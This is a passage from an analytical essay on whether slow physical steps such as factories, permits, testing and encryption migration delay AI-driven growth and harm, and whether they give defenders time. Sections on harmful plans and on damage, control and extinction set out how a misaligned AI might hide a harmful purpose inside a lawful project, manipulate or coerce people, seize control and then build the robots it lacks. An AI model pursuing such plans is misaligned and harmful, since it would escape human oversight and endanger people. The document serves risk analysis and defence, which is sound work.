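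But robots may need less touch sensing than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges says he thought that using a key would require force sensors. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did it with cameras alone after learning from more demonstrations. They were about five times slower than a person, though, and their average success rate across the challenges was about 52%.

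A reader of Inference Magazine suggests a useful way to separate the limits of a robot's control from the limits of its hardware. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in hours, so a very capable AI should be able to as well. Any task a skilled person can do with a remote-controlled robot is therefore one the hardware already allows. Tasks the operator can't do need better hardware, and developing it takes rounds of building and testing that an AI could reduce but probably not eliminate.

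Lee's other main objection is that robots need repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is useless to most businesses. Cotra asked whether it would be reasonable to extrapolate production once good robots existed and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts, but said the time it takes to make a robot durable and cheap to fix is not. He expects 10 to 20 years between the first fully capable prototype and 100 million or a billion robots at work. Epoch AI's more optimistic figures have output doubling yearly after 2030, so that factories would have built 100 million humanoids six or seven years after the surge in demand. That is faster than Lee expects, but it assumes that robots are good enough to sell when the surge begins.

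They also disagree about tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. Lee thinks chip factories rely on it so heavily that restarting them without their staff could take decades. Cotra thinks automating the factory work would be profitable because AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee doubts that replacing the workers would make a factory much faster, since most routine tasks are probably automated already and the remaining people fix what goes wrong.

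Cotra expects very capable systems to learn the rest by trial and error. That would be quick for adjusting a conveyor belt but much slower for making advanced chips, because each chip spends months in the factory, although engineers can detect many faults along the way. An AI that had worked beside the technicians for a few years would start with far more of their knowledge than one that had only read the manuals.

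The last few human tasks matter more for self-sufficiency than for growth. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that if people stopped doing farm work, tractors would stand idle and output would fall to zero, however much machinery farms own. She uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can first produce anything in a sector on their own. Binder's economy can grow twentyfold with people still doing one task in 20, but it might produce nothing if those people disappeared.

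Lee expects this remaining human work to persist because a specialised robot that does 99% of a job, with a person to carry parts to it and repair it, will usually be cheaper than a humanoid that does everything. The remaining 1% also has to be done on site around the world, whether at a mine in Chile or where technicians climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces. He would take rapid growth in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong. Their output is growing rapidly now, but mostly for research and publicity, so it is not yet strong evidence against his view.

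Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI systems running. She thinks millions of robots could eventually cut that to thousands, with people filling only small gaps. Lee thinks thousands is far too few, and that the number could be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions. He accepts that an AI could run a society of willing people, directing them through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra thinks the number matters because an AI could coerce or win over a few thousand people but not tens of millions.

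## Do harmful plans go through the slow steps?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from useful work, such as developing drugs, electrifying factories and running shops, where the people involved needed every part to work and mostly obeyed the rules. A harmful plan may only need to stop something from working, and a planner willing to cause mass harm is unlikely to wait for permits.

### Breaking one link

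Charles Jones's weak-links models predict slow gains from AI. At first he also found them reassuring about its dangers, but he later changed his mind. In February, Princeton (2026) summarised his work with Christopher Tonetti as implying a 75-year delay before explosive growth, which might give humanity time to deal with AI's risks. In his slides from May, he wrote that "harms can come quickly!", and by June he had told Stanford GSB (2026), his university's business school, that he was probably more worried than a year earlier. A chain of twenty links holds only if every link does, so someone who wants it to fail has to break only one.

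In the formula for research with θ = −1, cutting one task's output affects the total more than raising it by the same factor. Suppose twenty equally important tasks each have an output of 1. Raising one task's output tenfold increases the total by about 5%. Cutting it to a tenth lowers the total by 31%, and stopping the task lowers the total to zero.

Real systems are less fragile than the formula predicts, because they have spare parts and other ways of doing the same job. On 27 November the UK's Department for Work and Pensions announced that some of its online services were down, and later confirmed a cyberattack. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack "AI-enabled", and some services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. But benefit and pension payments continued as normal, according to IBTimes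 UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The government has not said who the attackers were or what they were trying to do, so the case is weak evidence of what a more determined attacker could achieve.

Jones's argument is about the target's chain, but an attacker has a chain of steps too. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a 90% chance, the attack works about one time in three. Jones responds that most harmful designs would probably fail, but a bad actor could ask an AI for a hundred of them. If each had a 1% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked.

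That calculation assumes that the designs fail for unrelated reasons. If they all share one mistaken assumption, producing more of them doesn't help. Somebody also has to carry out each design. Another attempt to break into a computer network takes a few hours and some money, while another attempt to build something may take months.

### The example plan without permission

Permits and safety reviews slow down only people who submit to them. Someone whose plan has the same steps as the filtration plant could ignore the approvals and run one round of tests instead of three.

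| Version of the plan | Design | Approvals | Construction | Tests | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful, human design | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Lawful, design 100 times faster | 0.04 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8.04 |
| Unlawful, human design | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Unlawful, design 100 times faster | 0.04 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4.04 |

Faster thinking helps a planner who ignores the rules more than one who follows them. The unlawful plan takes about four months with AI, while human planners breaking the same rules would need eight. AI therefore halves the time, whereas it shortens the lawful plan by only a third. Without AI, thinking takes up half of the unlawful plan's time, so its Amdahl limit is 2, compared with 1.5 for the lawful plan.

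However, the table's figures hold only if the planner can order equipment and hire builders as openly as the filtration firm can. If secrecy doubled the construction time, the plan would take seven months and lose most of its advantage over the lawful version.

Keeping workers ignorant of a plan's purpose also makes them less useful. Richard Feynman, who led a computing group on the American atomic bomb project, recalled that his young staff finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months. The group also began working on several problems at once, but they made that improvement because they understood the job. The account relies on Feynman's memory alone.

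Cutting tests can also make a harmful plan more likely to fail. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, spent years trying to make biological weapons. None of its biological attacks is known to have hurt anyone. Repeated failure did not make the cult harmless, since it then killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo underground. But a failed attempt can expose a plotter, whereas a filtration firm whose first design fails can try again.

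An AI might avoid the drawbacks of secrecy by hiding a harmful purpose inside a lawful project. It would then have to wait for permits, but it could buy and recruit like any other business. Ajeya Cotra points out that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating people into building what they need. A misaligned AI could choose between a fast plan that people might notice and a slower one that looks innocent.

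### Four kinds of harm

Amodei asks whether his "country of geniuses" could dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing. He treats terrorists who use AI as a separate danger. These routes face very different delays.

| Kind of harm | What faster thinking shortens | Slow steps that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Computer attack | Finding weaknesses, writing tools, trying them out | Getting past alert defenders, turning access into lasting harm |
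| Biological harm | Finding and combining information | Skilled laboratory work, tests on living things |
| Political influence | Writing, targeting and holding conversations | Reaching people, election dates, winning officials' obedience |
| Military force | Design, planning and tactics | Factories, parts, and crews or robots |

### Computer attacks

A computer attack comes closest to a plan that needs only thinking, because the target and the tools are software and most tests take seconds. The best measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

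The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has no deliberately planted weaknesses, unlike an earlier test network. Each model's goal was to take administrative control of the research systems without human help.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
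| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs. With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate on this network is very probably above 78%. AISI reported in April that the first model to get through an easier AISI network had succeeded in only three of ten attempts. The models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, work that takes human specialists a long time.

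Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. The computers ran automatic protection, but no security staff watched the network or responded. AISI also turned off a standard Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A setup mistake let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without passwords. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most companies rely on.

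The result may understate the danger. AISI regards it as a minimum because more money or a skilled human partner might improve on it. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he does not think the test proves that they could beat any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

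Tests on real products support his caution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Attacks outside the laboratory also remain fairly ordinary. The National Cyber Security Centre has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and IBTimes UK reports that they exploited known kinds of weakness but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before.

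Breaking into a computer network is only the first part of doing serious harm. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending at least six months inside the power companies' networks, learning how the equipment worked. The power came back within about six hours because engineers went to the substations and operated the switches by hand. An AI could probably do the six months of preparation in days. Keeping the power off would be much harder, because the AI would have to damage equipment that takes a long time to replace or attack faster than people could make repairs.

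### Biological harm

A biological attack also begins with information, but someone then has to do skilled work in a laboratory. Researchers have measured these two parts separately.

AI helps a great deal with the first. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which took as long as 13 hours. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate. A researcher from a separate laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

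That laboratory trial found that the models helped much less with hands-on work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models available in mid-2025, with their safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks without human guidance. Earlier trials of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or had been much shorter.

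Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not detect a moderate effect. The researchers later pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, and they completed one task about six days sooner.

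The participants' opinions fit these modest results. Those with AI found it less useful as the weeks passed, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show the hand movements involved. The models also gave wrong answers to some of the more specialised questions.

The trial is weak evidence about late 2026, since models are much better than they were in the summer of 2025 and would probably make fewer of those mistakes. It also tested novices, who lacked the manual skills that trained biologists already have. An AI might help trained biologists more by improving their plans or directing a robotic laboratory like those used to improve enzymes. No comparable trial has measured either effect.

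Unlike factory goods, living things multiply on their own, so an attacker would not need to increase production as the harm grew. But a computer cannot reliably predict how something new will behave in a whole population, and the tests that would settle the question are slow and easy to notice. An attacker who skipped them would be relying on an untested design, as the filtration firm would if it opened its plant without a trial. Jones's hundred designs would help only if somebody could make them all.

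### Political influence

An AI seeking political power could try to persuade people, and experiments show that chatbots are good at it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Among participants surveyed again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

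Opinions about candidates seem harder to change. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris. It moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of campaign advertisements in earlier elections. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland, where people had probably heard less about the candidates.

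The researchers in these experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign first has to get people's attention. Zhongren Chen and colleagues at Yale estimated that chatbots could win votes for $48 to $74 each, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. They also found that ordinary methods were easier to scale up. If a chatbot reaches one voter in ten and changes the votes of 4% of the people who talk to it, it changes 0.4% of all votes, which is enough to decide only a very close election.

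The limit on attention is weaker for an AI that people already consult. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so its makers do not have to persuade anyone to start a conversation. Users might notice if a popular chatbot began to favour one candidate, but a slight bias across millions of conversations would be hard to detect.

Someone who persuades people still has to turn their support into power. Elections happen on fixed dates, and building a movement takes years, even for people who later move very fast. Adolf Hitler joined what became the Nazi party in 1919 and became chancellor in January 1933. He then needed less than two months to get a law that let him govern without parliament.

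A coup is quicker than an election, but it depends on soldiers and officials obeying orders. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, and soldiers entered the parliament building. Enough members still met to vote against martial law, and he lifted it after about six hours. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded.

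Forethought has argued that AI could make coups easier by replacing people who might refuse to take part. Software can already replace some officials, but replacing soldiers would take large numbers of armed robots or drones. Those would have to be built in factories, a step that persuasion seemed to avoid.

### Military force

Military force depends most heavily on physical production. Better planning can make an army more effective, but it cannot supply missing ammunition. In the fastest large expansion on record, American factories went from building about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, doubling output each year on average. The government could redirect the whole economy and did not have to hide what it was doing.

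AI could speed up some of this by designing weapons that are easier to make and converting factories with fewer mistakes, and drones need much less equipment than aircraft did. Even so, Epoch AI's robot supply estimates measure output growth in months and years. A secret programme would be slower still, since it would have to hide the suppliers, electricity use and steady lorry traffic that a factory large enough to equip an army needs.

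Small forces can avoid most of this production but achieve less. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones, which it had smuggled deep into Russia, at airfields and hit about twenty aircraft by American estimates. The one-day attack took about eighteen months to prepare. Better planning might have shortened the preparation considerably, because much of it was organisation rather than manufacturing. But the drones could only destroy aircraft, and occupying the airfields would have needed an army.

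An AI might take over existing weapons instead of building new ones. The Zero Energy results make it more plausible that an AI could get into their computers, but most tanks, ships and aircraft still need crews. Someone who broke into these systems could disable the weapons much more easily than use them, which is another example of Jones's asymmetry. An AI could also try to trick countries into fighting each other. This would require no production and could do enormous damage without giving the AI control of anything.

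### Damage, control and extinction

The number of slow steps a harmful plan must go through therefore depends partly on its goal. A plan to cause damage needs the least physical capacity, because it can do terrible harm without taking control from anyone. A computer attack may need only rented computing power, and a biological attack might need a single laboratory. Jones's argument and the shortest timelines fit this kind of plan best.

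Control requires more, because whoever holds it has to make people comply and stop them from taking it back. For an AI, that includes protecting the data centres and power stations it runs on. Other people could provide much of that capacity. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. Governments already rule this way, since their leaders rely on others to do work such as repairing power lines. But governments have police, courts and citizens who are used to obeying, and an AI would have to capture or imitate these before enough people refused to cooperate.

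Causing human extinction would take the most slow steps, at least for an AI that aims to keep running, because it would first have to be able to operate without people. That requirement would not apply to an AI indifferent to its own survival, or to a person using AI to kill as many people as possible. Killing everyone would still be far harder than killing a great many, because some people live in remote places and others would isolate themselves once they understood the danger.

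An AI could also pursue these goals one after another. Once it had gained control, it could order people to build the factories and robots it lacked, and it would no longer have to hide them. Most of the years it needed to become self-sufficient might then pass after people had lost the power to stop it.

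## Do slow steps give defenders time?

An AI that needed its own factories before it could seize power would have to buy land and machines, draw a lot of electricity and hire people. Outsiders could notice any of this. Slow physical steps lengthen the warning time, which is the period between the first visible sign of a harmful plan and the point at which nobody can stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to set the pace of AI, see these slow steps as a reason for hope. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They think the long chain between a new capability and its effects gives people "many points of leverage", so the two worry less about how fast AI improves.

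Defenders also need to block only one of the steps an attacker depends on. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, although it had already been negotiating. Enriching uranium takes years, which gave the intelligence services time to find the suppliers.

Warning time helps only if somebody can use it. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, after years of talks, sanctions and broken agreements.

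### The side with less left to do

In the unlawful version of the filtration plan, construction and testing take four months whether people or AI do the design. If the first visible sign is a delivery of building materials, the warning time is the same either way. But using AI removes the months of human design work, during which a designer might have gone to the police.

A bottleneck helps whichever side needs less time to finish. Suppose the authorities need a month to notice the building work, a month to investigate and a month to get a court order. If the visible part of the plan took four months, they would stop it with a month to spare. If the plotters hired extra crews and skipped the test, the visible part would take only two months, and the authorities would be a month late.

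*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, gives a reason to expect defenders to fall behind. Technology would speed up more than human decisions or institutional schedules. If the past century's events had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

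### The encryption weaknesses of late 2026

In late 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Defenders have to take most of the slow steps in this case.

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets anyone check a digital signature. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, though nobody has built one. The US standards agency NIST therefore developed replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, and published the first three standards in August 2024, about eight years after it began, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. The two main standards rely on lattices, which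 are grids of points in many dimensions.

On 16 November Anthropic gave several cryptographers results about lattices that an internal Claude model had found. It published them on 30 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, released its assessment the same day. The most important result is a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind the two main standards faster than experts had thought possible, if the lattices are large enough.

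Block size matters because the new method's advantage is in how slowly its number of operations grows as blocks get larger. If *n* is the size of each block of the lattice, the number of operations grows like 2^*n* for an exponential attack and roughly like *n*^(log *n*) for the new method. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the first from 2^256 to 2^512 and the second only from 2^64 to 2^81, leaving out the new method's enormous fixed overhead. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The standards also gain security by adding blocks of the same size, so their stronger versions don't have the larger blocks that would favour the new method.

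The panel expects others to improve the attack soon. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the systems those standards replace. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

The other findings are secret. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. A day later the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was valid and unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin 2026,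 *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment does not fit this case well, because the discovery mattered before either company had released the model that made it.

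Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer may be able to attack elliptic curves with 256-bit keys. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256, one of these curves, was "broken". Cryptographers call a curve broken when someone finds an attack clearly faster than the best known one. The best known attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, so one that took 2^100 would count, although it would still need far too much computation to be usable.

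The guidance is weak evidence that anyone has weakened the methods it tells operators to remove, because none of them is currently approved for those networks anyway. Google and Mozilla nevertheless announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, according to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

The lattice attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has built, so defenders have years to respond. If attackers can exploit the secret weaknesses on ordinary computers, that delay does not protect the systems in use today.

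### Sixty hours to find, years to replace

AI can find such weaknesses quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The model developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no production system uses HAWK. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how long the secret discoveries took.

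Replacing encryption takes years. The table combines US deadlines from MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* with British deadlines from ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| NIST begins work on replacements | 2016 |
| First three standards | August 2024 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic finish moving their own systems | First half of 2027 |
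| British organisations have a plan | 2028 |
| US agencies' most important systems use new methods for agreeing keys | End of 2030 |
| The same systems use new signatures | End of 2031 |
| All remaining systems in both countries | 2035 |

The official dates may change, since NIST plans a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. But past changes were slow too. Qryptonic (2025), a company that sells help with such changes, says that replacing the older cipher Triple DES with AES took 23 years. That roughly matches the official record, in which AES became a US standard in 2001 and NIST allowed Triple DES for encryption until the end of 2023.

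Switching to post-quantum encryption is slow because many applications and devices contain their own copy of the encryption software, and their owners often do not know where all the copies are. Some equipment checks its software using a method built into the hardware, so the owner may have to replace the device, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic can move faster because they control most of their own systems, while a hospital has to wait for the maker of each scanner and pump.

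Some of the damage would also be retroactive, because the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule, if information must stay secret for *x* years and replacing the encryption takes *y* years, the old encryption has to hold for at least *x* + *y* years. For example, if the replacement is finished in 2031, medical records encrypted just before then that should stay private for 20 years would need the old encryption to hold until 2051. Replacing signatures is less urgent, because an attacker can't forge them until the signature method is broken.

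This case still gives the hopeful argument some support. The replacements were ready because NIST started work long before anyone could break the old methods. The companies that found the weaknesses also reported them. Knodel (2026) concludes in *How to Respond* that there is "plenty of time" to finish the move. She bases this mainly on the panel's assessment of the lattice attack, so her conclusion is less reassuring about the secret findings.

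### Software flaws

Defenders also have little time when someone publishes a flaw in ordinary software. On 29 November 2025 the security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw that let attackers take over servers running React, a popular tool for building websites. React's developers released a fix on 3 December. Within hours, Amazon saw groups linked to China trying to exploit the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency gave federal bodies until 26 December to install the fix, then moved the deadline up to 12 December.

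Most organisations are slower. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report looked at flaws in devices that connect company networks to the internet, such as remote-access servers. Companies fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and the median repair took 32 days.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Cryptonewz (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's Mythos model had turned a publicly known flaw in Linux into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000. A skilled person would normally need weeks. When attackers needed weeks, an organisation that took a month to install fixes was often safe for much of that month.

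It is unclear how much harm this has done. UA.News' *Anthropic reports theoretical weaknesses in two US crypto standards* describes a Reuters survey of 16 companies that work on computer security or insure against attacks. Some reported 30% to 100% more breaches in October than in earlier periods. The sample is small, and the companies compared October with different periods.

### Making laws for AI

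The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had barely considered. The law came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for those models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for many high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

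The United States has no equivalent law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, according to the newsletter Transformer, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would double five times in those 18 months, so by the time the evaluators started, models would be able to do tasks 32 times as long as when the law passed.

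Legislators can move much faster in an emergency. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Officials had a head start because they had already drafted a bill for a flu pandemic. Parliament could also see hospitals in Italy filling up. An AI plan with few visible signs might not alarm legislators until it was nearly complete.

### Can AI shorten the defenders' own steps?

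AI already helps with the defenders' thinking. The cryptographers' panel used AI models to estimate the cost of Anthropic's attack. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the finalists' programs found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, in an average of 45 minutes.

Installation time limits how much defenders gain from writing fixes faster. If developers take four days to write a fix and a company takes 32 to install it, the repair takes 36 days, and writing the fix in an hour would make it only about 12% faster. AI agents could also test and install fixes, but many companies would have to let them change important systems without a person checking each step.

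Rushed defenses can also cause disruption. On 5 December 2025, the internet company Cloudflare changed its systems to protect customers from the React flaw and accidentally caused a roughly 25-minute outage that affected about 28% of its web traffic. Soghoian fears that a rushed change of encryption would cause greater disruption.

Approvals also take time. Before American agencies can buy an encryption product, a NIST programme has to validate it. Officials there told CyberScoop that their queue would be much shorter if they had not recently lost staff. AI could read some of the paperwork, but the government would have to accept its judgement or hire more people to check it.

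Defenders gain the most time by doing the slow work before they need it. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to design systems so that owners can replace encryption methods without interrupting operations. Owners can also combine two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Governments could prepare for AI emergencies by giving a regulator emergency powers in advance, although a regulator with broad powers could misuse them.

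### Would rivalry use up the delay?

A delay that gives defenders time also gives competitors time to catch up, so companies and governments have a reason to shorten it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings instead.

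They have a good argument, because two companies found such weaknesses separately within months. Others could probably do the same once their models are good enough. If the nearest rival were a year behind, secrecy would gain about a year, but the most important US government systems have until the end of 2030. The companies also have a commercial interest in continuing the research, even if their argument is sound.

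Governments may not want to remove every weakness either. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these and kept them secret so it could read other countries' messages. Nobody without access to classified information can say. If the NSA did, rivalry between countries had already used up some of the time defenders could have spent replacing the old methods.

Rivalry can also speed up defence. Competing large technology companies publicly backed the move to new encryption on the day of the government's warning, and a browser maker that leaves users exposed may lose them to another. This incentive is weaker for public water systems, whose customers cannot easily switch. It is weaker still for countries considering restraint, since a country that delays an automated arms industry to make it safer bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while its neighbours share the benefit.

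### Signs that warning time is shrinking

For software, the most useful comparison is between how soon attackers use a published flaw and how long most organisations take to install the fix. Attackers were already faster in the React case. Defenders would be losing time if that gap widened, or if more attacks began before a fix existed.

When a few companies keep a discovery secret, the time this gives defenders depends on how long others take to make the same discovery independently. If openly available models could find the same weaknesses a month after the leading laboratories did, secrecy would help very little. A more efficient attack would also be a warning to defenders. On 23 November researchers published a way of using AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.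 If further work keeps reducing the size of quantum computer the attack needs, RSA will fail sooner.

Official deadlines are harder to interpret, because NIST might bring its dates forward out of caution even if the danger had not changed. It is more worrying when safety tests quickly go out of date, as the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network did. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields.

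For factories and robots, the signs that defenders have less chance to detect a project would be shorter construction times and less need for outsiders. If a car factory like Tesla's in Shanghai opened in three months instead of eight, inspectors would have less time to learn about it. If robot crews built it with parts made on site, inspectors would have fewer suppliers and workers to learn from. Satellite images could still show the building, but not what its owner intended to make there.
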